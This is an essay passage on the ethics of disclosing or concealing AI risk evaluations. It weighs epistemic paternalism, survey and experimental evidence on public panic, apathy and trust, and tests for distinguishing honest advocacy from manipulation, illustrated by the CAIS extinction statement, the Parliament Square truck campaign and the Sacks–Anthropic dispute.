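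Moore points out that well-leading cannot work if the speaker admits to it, so it fails Kant's publicity test. It also works only on people who already trust the speaker, and the Climategate controversy began with people who did not. Moore thinks distrust can be useful because it leads people to investigate experts and set up safeguards that make them more trustworthy. People who cannot judge climate scientists for themselves can rely on intermediaries, such as the House of Commons committee, which ran one of the eight investigations into the emails. Intermediaries can correct the public's false picture of science, but only if they have access to the evidence.

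Outsiders may also improve the science. AIDS activists challenged researchers' ideas of how to run a good clinical trial, and Moore thinks both sides can learn from such arguments even when the critics start with a mistaken view of science. He considers the suggestion that we judge experts by their results instead of watching them work, as an investor might judge a fund manager by annual returns. This does not suit warnings about climate change or AI, because such warnings are meant to get people to act before anyone can see whether they were right.

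Figdor objects that John takes people's deference to science for granted. In her view, scientific institutions have to compete with companies, partisan media and others to be believed, and people accept what they hear from whichever source they rank highest. Sincerity, transparency and honesty matter most for institutions that cannot assume people will rank them first. AI evaluators are in that position, since most people have never heard of them.

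*Lying increases trust in science* gives some support to John's fears. It argues that openness about good news raises trust in science, while openness about bad news lowers it. It concludes, with regret, that lying is currently the best way to increase public trust, and recommends teaching people that science is fallible. But Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) warns that trust erodes when people suspect that somebody is withholding information "for their own good". Both may be right, if concealment preserves trust until people suspect it. Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects John's view that it is permissible to lie or conceal information for the sake of trust.

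John and Moore agree that the aim should be for people to trust experts who deserve it. If evaluators hide everything untidy about their work, the public cannot tell careful evaluators from careless ones who hide the same things. The problem is worse when nobody else can check the work, as with an unreleased model.

### Better beliefs or better outcomes?

Most of the reasons people give for concealing AI risk have little to do with improving anyone's beliefs. One way to identify those that do is to ask whether evaluators would still want to hide a result if they knew everyone would understand it perfectly. Evaluators who are silent only because voters would exaggerate the danger would no longer have a reason to hide it, so they are epistemic paternalists. Evaluators who worry that rival laboratories will race to copy the model would have even more reason to hide it, because they fear that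 rivals will learn something true. Evaluators who want to prevent a ban that they think well-informed legislators might pass would also stay silent, because they are trying to control what legislators do, whether or not this improves what legislators believe.

Even judges may not be pure epistemic paternalists. Jackson observes that a judge who excludes evidence mainly wants the court to convict the guilty and free the innocent, and would probably be less keen to correct the jury's false beliefs if they would lead to the right verdict. Jackson concludes that if epistemic paternalism requires caring only about people's beliefs, it is very rare, and may be limited to cases such as a lecturer trying to get students to understand quantum mechanics.

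Bullock argues in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* that epistemic paternalists face a dilemma. If they value true beliefs because these are good for people, they have to allow officials to spread false beliefs whenever those would be better for people. American officials campaigning against drugs, for example, have made false claims, such as that marijuana turns people into "crazed killers". If the claims had kept people off drugs, those people might have been healthier and happier, though more ignorant. If paternalists instead value true beliefs for their own sake, the gain seems too small to justify the intrusion. Bullock imagines secretly playing physics lectures to somebody asleep, so that she learns facts that will never matter to her. Almost everyone would think she had a right to complain.

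Information stewards who want better outcomes therefore cannot simply rely on the case for epistemic paternalism. A judge who improves a jury's beliefs by excluding evidence can say that he is helping the jurors find out what happened, which they were already trying to do. Researchers can test this claim by checking whether mock jurors reach the truth more often without the evidence. But the evaluators who want to prevent a ban have to show that the ban would be bad, which is a matter of values as well as facts. They then have to explain why their view should prevail over the one legislators would have reached if they had known the truth. Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions don't help the evaluators, because those conditions apply only to interference that aims to improve people's beliefs.

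The case for ordinary paternalism may not justify evaluators who mislead today's voters to protect foreigners or future generations. A paternalist acts for the good of the people she interferes with, but these evaluators are treating the voters as a danger to others. Voters sometimes are a danger to others, but courts and legislatures normally decide when to restrict one group for the sake of another, and they have to give their reasons.

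This harder justification is sometimes available, because much more can be at stake than the accuracy of someone's beliefs. A scientist who withholds instructions for making a deadly virus is trying to prevent harm, and hardly anyone would object. As with the evaluators' own result, though, hiding the method is much easier to justify than hiding the fact that an AI model can supply it.

Many evaluators will have mixed motives. Someone may sincerely believe that a report would cause panic and also dislike the law that a panicking legislature would pass. She can learn about her motives by asking whether she worries equally about mistakes in the other direction. If she withholds an alarming report because it would alarm readers too much, she should be just as ready to withhold a reassuring one that would reassure them too much. The economist Dani Rodrik, whom Moore quotes, says that his colleagues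 express many different views about trade agreements in seminars but leave out their doubts in public, to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians". Economists who cared only about accuracy would have worried as much about people who thought too well of free trade.

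## Does candour cause panic, apathy or distrust? The evidence

People who argue for keeping quiet about AI risk usually predict that a frank account would make the public panic, lose interest or stop trusting scientists. Ahlstrom-Vij's burden-of-proof condition requires anyone who relies on such a prediction to have evidence for it. There is a fair amount of evidence, though much of it comes from subjects other than AI.

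### How worried are people already?

Much of the American public is already worried about AI without having heard from the thirty evaluators. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released on 30 September, found 38% of adults very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When the pollsters offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. People can evidently be this worried and still favour fairly moderate policies.

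Other polls had similar results. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that 89% of 1,928 adults polled in Britain in late 2025 agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are "proved to be safe, even if this slows things down".

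It is easy to agree with a statement like that, and the wording of a question can change the results a lot. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, asked Americans how large various risks from AI were. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, while 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing and 73% a high risk of AI hacking secure computers. The extinction figure is compatible with Quinnipiac's 73%, because someone can be concerned about an outcome she thinks unlikely. But an advocate could make the public look either terrified or fairly relaxed by quoting only one of those two figures.

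Agreement is also different from priority. In an earlier poll on the 2023 statement that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, to which Lazar and colleagues replied, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. In Rethink Priorities' follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common objection, raised by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more.

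Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who picked AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. In October, AI was about level with crime and taxes but far below inflation, at 61%. In the same survey, 66% wanted more regulation of AI, so most people who wanted more regulation did not put AI among their top five issues.

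The tripling is some evidence against the view that warnings make people stop paying attention, since it came in a year when even the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. It doesn't prove that the warnings worked, because the attack on Hugging Face and local fights over data centres happened in the same year, and many of the people who chose AI were probably thinking about their jobs.

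### Does talk of extinction make people switch off?

The best-known evidence for apathy is in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI and other causes. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced, but they admit that they are inferring this from research on other subjects.

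They then tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

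This method is good at ranking messages but cannot show whether any of them works. If all 18 messages had made people more willing to write to their representatives, one theme would still have come last. The researchers also did not observe whether anyone actually wrote to a representative. Each theme had only three messages, and a single line about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health. A different three sentences about extinction might have done better or worse. Messages about weapons of mass destruction got a modest response but did better than those about existential risk, so the problem with existential risk may be that people can't picture it, more than that catastrophe bores them.

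Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, published a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. It too found that extinction moved people to act less than any other harm tested, scoring 14 on an index where environmental damage scored 100. But jobs scored only 58, so the two studies agree on which harm moves people least but not on which moves them most.

Candour does better in experiments that measure concern than in those that compare messages. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain across three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, and no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In another experiment, described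 in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each received one of several stories about harm from AI, and every story raised concern.

These results suggest that campaigners who want to mobilise many people should probably talk about something other than extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend this, hoping that rules such as mandatory safety testing, if passed to address everyday harms, would also reduce catastrophic ones. Whether choosing a message this way is manipulative is a separate question. But public apathy doesn't justify hiding a result, just as voters' reluctance to read technical reports doesn't.

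### Panic is rare, but overreaction is not

Sociologists have looked for panic in disasters since the 1950s and have mostly not found it, although officials and film-makers tend to expect it. In *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), Lee Clarke reviewed half a century of this work and concluded that people in disasters rarely lose control and often help one another, including strangers. About 17,400 people were in the World Trade Center's twin towers on 11 September 2001, and federal investigators found that 99% of those below the impact floors got out. John Drury and colleagues studied survivors of the 2005 London Underground bombings and found many accounts of people sharing water and comforting the injured, and few of anyone behaving selfishly.

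Unlike a fire, the danger described in an evaluator's report is uncertain and perhaps years away, and readers don't learn from the report how to get to safety. People who stay calm while evacuating a burning building might still make poor decisions after weeks of alarming news.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 is a closer but less comfortable comparison. Two days after the reactor began to fail, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles, roughly 3,400 people, to leave. Researchers later estimated that about 144,000 people within fifteen miles had left, some forty times as many as he had advised to go. Most drove off in an orderly way to stay with friends or relatives, so this was not panic. One explanation for the numbers is that the authorities and the company had been contradicting each other for two days, and families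 who couldn't tell whom to believe took the cautious option. The episode seems at least as good an argument for giving people a clear account early as for a steward's claim that they overreact to warnings.

### The attacks of April 2026

Averages cannot rule out a violent reaction by a few people. Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages over two years on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Within 48 hours police also arrested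 two people for shooting at Altman's house, but they reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

This does not show whether warnings about AI caused the first attack. Many people have read the same books without hurting anyone, and a young man drawn to violence may find a cause anywhere. Transformer points out that decades of frank talk about climate change have not led to the violence against oil executives one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. It also argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do.

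It is still reasonable to worry that warnings could lead a few people to violence, because surveys and experiments could not detect such a rare effect. If warnings made one adult in ten million violent, that would be about 26 people in the United States, and a study of 1,000 people would almost certainly include none of them. This possibility is a reason to word warnings carefully. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the extinction statement, parted ways with its new director of public engagement after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the wording. The possibility of violence is a much weaker reason to withhold a test result, because publishing one doesn't require naming an enemy or proposing a remedy.

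### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Stephen John feared that people would take a scientist's doubts as a sign of incompetence. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested a similar idea in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment in a live article on the BBC News website. Some participants read only a figure on a subject such as unemployment or global warming. Others read the figure with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true number might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. An evaluator who thinks there is a 5% chance that a model will help start an epidemic would therefore do better to write "between 2% and 10%" than "this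 is very uncertain".

Candour may reduce support for a policy without reducing trust. John Kerr and colleagues, in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), gave British participants either a persuasive message or a balanced one that included risks and gaps in the evidence. For COVID-19 vaccines, people found the two messages equally trustworthy and were equally willing to be vaccinated. For nuclear power, they trusted the balanced message more, but those who read the persuasive one were more in favour of nuclear power. So one-sided messages can win support even when people trust them less. People who want a particular law passed are probably tempted to use such messages more for this reason than because they fear losing trust.

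The effects of disclosing uncertainty also depend on its kind. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments in 2020 and found that error ranges and similar technical uncertainty usually did no harm, while news that experts disagreed tended to have bad effects. This counts against Pamuk's proposal that advisers publish their dissents, at least if trust is the only aim. But if eight out of thirty evaluators do think the danger is serious, it is reasonable for the public to trust the group less after learning this.

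Most of these experiments measure trust once, minutes after people read something, but a steward also has to consider what happens when the facts come out. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) told 328 British adults about a COVID-19 vaccine, either confidently or with an admission of uncertainty, and later told them that the vaccine was less effective than the announcement had suggested. Trust fell more among those who had received the confident announcement. The study was small and the announcement hypothetical, but it resembles the steward's position more closely than the larger studies do.

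### What happened after the mask advice

Pamuk's example, the American advice on masks in early 2020, shows how hard it is to trace such damage outside an experiment. On 29 February the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. In the same tweet he wrote that masks were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus" and that health workers needed them. On 8 March Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, told the television programme *60 Minutes* that there was no reason to be walking around with a mask, though he said one might block a droplet. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth face coverings for everyone.

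The evidence on masks in February was thin, but it did not justify saying flatly that they were "not effective". Trials of masks against influenza had given mixed results. In 2019 the World Health Organization had conditionally recommended masks for people without symptoms in a severe influenza pandemic. It acknowledged that there was no good evidence that masks reduced transmission, but thought it plausible that they would. By late March it was much clearer that people without symptoms were spreading the new virus, which strengthened the case for everyone to wear a mask.

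The evidence on how far officials shaped the message to prevent hoarding is less clear than their critics assume. In June Fauci told the financial website TheStreet that public health experts had been concerned about the short supply of masks. But he seems to have believed most of what he told the public, because on 5 February he had written in a private email to a former health secretary that ordinary drugstore masks were not really effective at keeping out the virus. The worst feature of the message was that its problem was obvious. As the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times on 17 March, people wondered why masks would protect doctors and nurses but not them.

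Polls do not show an immediate collapse in trust. In mid-April 2020, about two weeks after the reversal on masks, KFF, a health policy organisation, found that 83% of Americans trusted the CDC to give reliable information about the virus and 78% trusted Fauci. By September the figures were 67% and 68%. Republicans' trust in Fauci had fallen from 77% to 48%, while Democrats' had risen from 80% to 86%. If the mask advice had been the main cause, Democrats would probably have lost some trust in him too. President Trump's quarrels with his own scientists are a more likely explanation for most of the gap between the parties.

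The longer-term evidence is a bit less favourable to the officials. Gillian SteelFisher and colleagues surveyed 4,208 American adults in February 2022 and found that people with little trust in public health agencies mainly thought the agencies' recommendations were politically influenced and inconsistent. The mask reversal was one conspicuous inconsistency among many, and no study seems to have isolated its effect. It is fair to say that the episode gave people a reason for distrust that they still cite, but not that it destroyed trust in American public health.

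AI experts would start from a weaker position. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* reports that half the public do not feel represented in current decisions about AI. But when Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, independent experts were the most popular choice, at 48%. Evaluators therefore have some trust to lose, and people might well stop thinking of them as independent if it emerged that they had been hiding results for a company.

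### What people conclude when they hear the arguments

A deliberative poll on AI risk would test the stewards' predictions better than any of this evidence, because its participants would be representative and informed. In 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held one on AI with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, but it was about how chatbots should behave. Nobody appears to have published a comparable poll on catastrophic risk.

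The closest evidence comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed the audience at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, gave the talk, which was based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Trippenbach and colleagues had cited that phrase as the kind of message most people would dismiss. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event.

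Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change look larger than it was. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimate and none lowering it. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

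The audience was not representative of the public. People who choose to spend an evening at a talk with that title are unusual, and their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Some may also have felt obliged to give the speaker the answer he wanted. Still, the talk did not make them dismiss the subject. The share who strongly agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

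A steward could also find support here, because the newcomers became noticeably more confident in their estimates after about an hour with one speaker who had a firm view. A single frightening report might have the same effect, though Kestin and Soares did not check whether the effect lasted. But a talk by a committed advocate differs from a report by evaluators who explain their doubts. The thirty evaluators could learn how people react to the second kind without revealing their secret. They could show a few hundred randomly chosen people a realistic report about an invented model, then ask what they believed and what they wanted done. This would take a few weeks and cost very little compared with testing a model. Until the evaluators try something like this, their belief that the public would misread the real report is a guess.

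## Telling legitimate advocacy from manipulation

Campaigners who fear extinction from AI may talk to voters about jobs instead, because messages about jobs do better in tests. Critics could call this manipulative even if everything the campaigners say is true. The charge is serious in a democracy, since voters who support a law only because someone manipulated them have hardly consented to it. But advocates for AI safety have to persuade people, and a rule against ever making a danger vivid would silence most of them.

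### What makes influence manipulative

Manipulation is usually thought to lie somewhere between coercion and rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several attempts to say where.

On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine, but very little political advocacy resembles it. If any appeal to emotion counts as bypassing reason, the account covers too much. Graphic warnings about smoking appeal to emotion and may give smokers no new information, yet few of us think health officials are manipulating anyone by using them.

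The philosopher Robert Noggle thinks that manipulators try to give people faulty states of mind. A belief is faulty if it is false, and an emotion is faulty if it does not suit the situation. Attention is faulty if someone dwells on a thing that hardly matters to her choice. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) discusses a television advertisement from the 1964 American election in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion. A voiceover insinuates that Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, would start a nuclear war. The advertisement's purpose was obvious. If it was manipulative, that is presumably because it made voters more afraid of Goldwater than they should have been.

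Philosophers disagree about whether the state of mind a manipulator induces has to be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's own opinion. On the first view, someone who thinks the danger from AI is tiny has to call even a sincere warning manipulative, so the dispute about manipulation becomes a dispute about AI risk. Claudia Mills avoids this problem. In her view, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, so a sincere alarmist can be wrong without being manipulative.

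Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which works in ways people are not aware of and could not easily notice. This explains why people who discover it feel that someone has been controlling them. The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative although nobody hides them. Defenders of the account can reply that people who know they are being nagged can still make up their own minds.

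None of these definitions is generally accepted, and Shlomo Cohen argues that no definition can draw a sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests finding the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. We can do this for advocacy without agreeing on a definition of manipulation.

### Five tests for an advocate

1. **She believes what she says.** This comes from Mills's account.
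2. **She leaves out nothing her audience would need.** A true but partial story can produce the false beliefs and misplaced attention that concern Noggle.
3. **Her audience knows who is speaking and who is paying.** Otherwise her motives are hidden, even if her message isn't.
4. **Critics can answer her.** The political theorist Keith Dowding thinks an honest persuader wants to reach the truth together with her listener and is willing to change her own mind. Outsiders can't observe that, but they can see whether critics have the chance, and the evidence, to reply.
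5. **Her message would still work if she explained her method.** This follows from the hidden-influence account, and it resembles Kant's publicity test.

Under Dowding's stricter version of the first test, persuaders may offer only the reasons that convinced them and appeal only to emotions they feel themselves, on the same grounds. The campaigners who fear extinction but talk about jobs would fail. That seems too strict, since people with different values often support the same law for different reasons. Rawls allowed citizens to argue from other people's beliefs, provided they were open about doing so. By that standard, the campaigners are fine if they believe AI threatens jobs and are open about their fear of extinction. If they hide that fear because voters would trust them less, they have trouble with both omission and exposure.

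The test about omission needs a limit, because every speaker omits nearly everything. A reasonable limit is to count an omission only if it would change what a sensible listener decides, as the missing result did for the committee considering a licensing law. A speaker who publishes everything can still fail the test. Noggle describes Andrew Sabl's worry about political teams that release huge amounts of information and then supply a slanted summary to make sense of it. An AI company could do the same by publishing a 400-page safety report with a slanted summary.

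Noggle also raises the problem that dozens of people may work on one advertisement, and some of them may think its argument is poor. It is probably best to consider what the people who approved the final version thought of it. The tests also miss open pressure. A donor who tells a research group to change its conclusions or lose its grant might pass all five, so we need a different objection to his conduct.

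Failing a test counts against a message but does not always rule it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, and most people would let him. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone may think the same reasoning allows her to manipulate legislators. But legislators have done nothing comparable to planting a bomb, and the interrogator had already tried giving honest reasons.

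### Twenty-two words about extinction

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was short so that people could sign it even if they disagreed about particular risks and remedies. He also thought a long list of proposals "dilutes the message".

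Critics say the statement hid disagreement among experts. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) point out that experts disagree about whether AGI would be a threat or a blessing, and also about whether AI will transform society at all. They think the second dispute depends less on technical knowledge than on people's views of history and of how technologies develop. If so, a long list of computer scientists' signatures is weaker evidence about the future than it looks. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, the most famous signatory, who has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed".

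However, it is António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, whom they accuse of glossing over these divisions. Less than two weeks after the statement appeared, he said that the scientists and experts who designed AI had declared it an existential threat. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* refers only to "the growing number of experts and public figures" who take the most severe risks seriously, and the statement itself does not claim a consensus. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was less careful. It claimed that the coalition was "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, but a list of signatures shows only that the signatories think so. The press release did mention that Meta's leaders had not signed.

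The signatories probably believed what they signed. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced such fears only in private. Lazar and colleagues argued that executives who thought their current systems, or the next ones, might kill everybody should shut down their data centres. But an executive might sincerely think that the danger is some years away, or that a less careful rival would take her place if she stopped.

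The hardest question is whether the statement left out something readers needed. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it alongside people who put it at 50%. Readers need to know the signatories' estimates to decide whether to support a moratorium. They may not need them to decide whether the risk deserves attention, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people already means 80 million expected deaths. The statement was therefore an adequate request for attention but a poor basis for any particular law.

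The statement does well on the remaining tests. The signatories gave their names, and Open Philanthropy had published a grant of about $5 million to the center the year before. Lazar and colleagues replied on the day the statement came out. The organisers were open about their strategy. An online announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of bringing the subject "further into the overton window", the range of politically respectable positions. Readers who knew this would still have learned that Hinton and the heads of three leading AI companies were worried. Hendrycks told ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", though a table of the signatories' own probabilities would have given it more information.

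### The truck in Parliament Square

In October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI safety summit, a truck drove round Parliament Square in London playing a video. In it Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% and the overall chance of "doom" at 50%. Sam Altman said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". The back of the truck carried the slogan "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". Responsible scaling policies are companies' promises to add safeguards, or to pause, when their models reach certain levels of danger.

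The campaign, Control AI, still named nobody on its website on 18 October. It later named Andrea Miotti as its director and said he also worked at Conjecture, an AI start-up. Much of the argument about the truck took place in the comments on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023), an essay in which Conjecture's chief executive and a colleague accused other people in AI safety of hiding their real beliefs.

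Eric Neyman, who disclosed that he worked with Christiano, thought the truck was an attack on Christiano and asked Leahy and Alfour what connection they had with the campaign. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, thought the quotations were accurate but worried that passers-by would assume the people in the video shared the campaign's view of responsible scaling. Daniel Filan defended anonymous political speech, because people may need protection from unfair retaliation and others can answer an argument without knowing who made it.

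Filan's view has historical precedent. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay defended the American Constitution under the name "Publius", and readers could judge their essays without knowing who wrote them. Similarly, anyone could check the truck's quotations. But a name matters more when it would affect how people interpret the message, and some viewers would have wanted to know that a man from an AI start-up was directing a campaign about rules for AI companies.

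Naming Miotti did not solve Habryka's problem. A message can leave out something important even if every quotation in it is accurate. Nobody could have guessed from the truck that Christiano supported responsible scaling policies as a step towards regulation. The word "doom" was also misleading without an explanation. In a blog post that April, Christiano had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The second figure included disasters other than a takeover. A commuter who saw "50%" and "doom" on the truck would probably have taken it as the chance that AI would kill her.

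### Was Anthropic spreading fear for profit?

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark had described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Clark wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

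The accusation is that Anthropic is wrong about the danger, would profit from rules that the fear produces, and does not believe its own warnings. The first two claims could be true of an honest company. On Mills's account, only the third would make Anthropic manipulative. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took insincerity to be the core of the charge, which he called a convenient line for people who want AI to develop faster.

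The evidence on sincerity is limited but mostly favours Clark. He first gave the essay as a speech at a conference in Berkeley, and a TechCrunch reporter in the audience wrote in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that it felt like a genuine account of his reservations. The article also says that a sophisticated strategy probably would not involve making an enemy of the federal government. That point is better evidence than the reporter's impression, because a company that only wanted favourable rules would have good reason to stay friendly with the people who write them.

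Sacks was right that regulation can protect large companies. Suppose safety reporting costs $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to endorse SB 53, a California law that requires large AI companies to report on safety, so it is fair to ask whether the company expected to benefit.

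Anthropic's first answer was mainly about its relations with the government. According to The Decoder, Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. A week later Dario Amodei, the chief executive, published a longer reply. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Amodei rebutted the claims and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. Agreeing with Vance doesn't show that the warnings are honest. Amodei's better argument was that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so the start-up in the example would pay nothing. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is a good answer about SB 53, but it doesn't show what Anthropic hopes to gain from other laws.

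Clark's essay made it clear that he worked for Anthropic, and Sacks replied without difficulty. But critics cannot examine Anthropic's unreleased models to check how mysterious they are. Clark's word "creature" also suggests that the systems are alive, which is a stronger claim than saying that engineers do not fully understand them. Anthropic could help by publishing more of its evidence and saying plainly how each rule it supports would affect its competitors. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the government, so people could reasonably have asked him a similar question about the rules he opposed.

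### Being effective and being honest

Climate scientists were having this argument long before AI researchers. In 1989 the climatologist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists were in a "double ethical bind". As scientists they had promised to tell the whole truth, including all their doubts, but as human beings they also wanted to prevent a disaster, which required public support and a lot of media coverage. Schneider said they therefore had to offer "scary scenarios", make simple and dramatic statements, and say little about their doubts. He said each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest".

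Critics often leave out Schneider's next sentence, "I hope that means being both," and treat the rest of the quotation as a confession. Anyone who knowingly omits that sentence while accusing Schneider of dishonesty fails the test about omission.

The complete quotation is still uncomfortable, because Schneider hoped scientists could be both effective and honest but didn't say what they should do when they can't be both. He later gave a fuller answer in a 1996 reply to the economist Julian Simon, in which he rejected the idea that the end justifies the means. He wanted scientists to separate what could happen, and how likely it was, from what people should do about it, which he regarded as a choice about values. He also wanted them to explain which of their probabilities were subjective. For short interviews, he recommended metaphors that conveyed both urgency and uncertainty, with longer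 articles and books for anyone who wanted the details.

This is good advice for the thirty evaluators, but most people who hear a short warning will never read the book, so the warning has to be fair by itself. It usually can be, since stating a probability such as "one chance in twenty" takes only four words.

### If every message has a frame

One might object that nobody could pass these tests. Every speaker has to choose what to say and how to frame it, so perhaps nobody can draw a line between advocacy and manipulation. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, and there is some evidence that patients are more likely to agree to the operation if they hear the survival rate. Even a surgeon who gives both figures must put one of them first.

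The political scientist William Riker used a similar argument to defend the chairman of a flying club. The members were voting on which planes to lease, and the chairman set the order of the votes to get the result he preferred. Different orders would have produced different winners, and no order was neutral. Riker thought it odd to "require a man to act against himself" by choosing an order that would make him lose.

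The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump someone competing with him for a job out of the door just as it closes. Noggle similarly argues that although there may be no uniquely correct way to draw electoral districts, it is still wrong to draw them so that some people's votes hardly count.

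Speakers can also reduce the effect of a frame. Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. An advocate who wants to make it compulsory will prefer to say that it halves the risk, while an opponent will prefer to say that it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 98% to 99%. Either could give the original two numbers instead. If the advocate would not want her audience to hear the opponent's version too, she is relying partly on the frame to persuade them.

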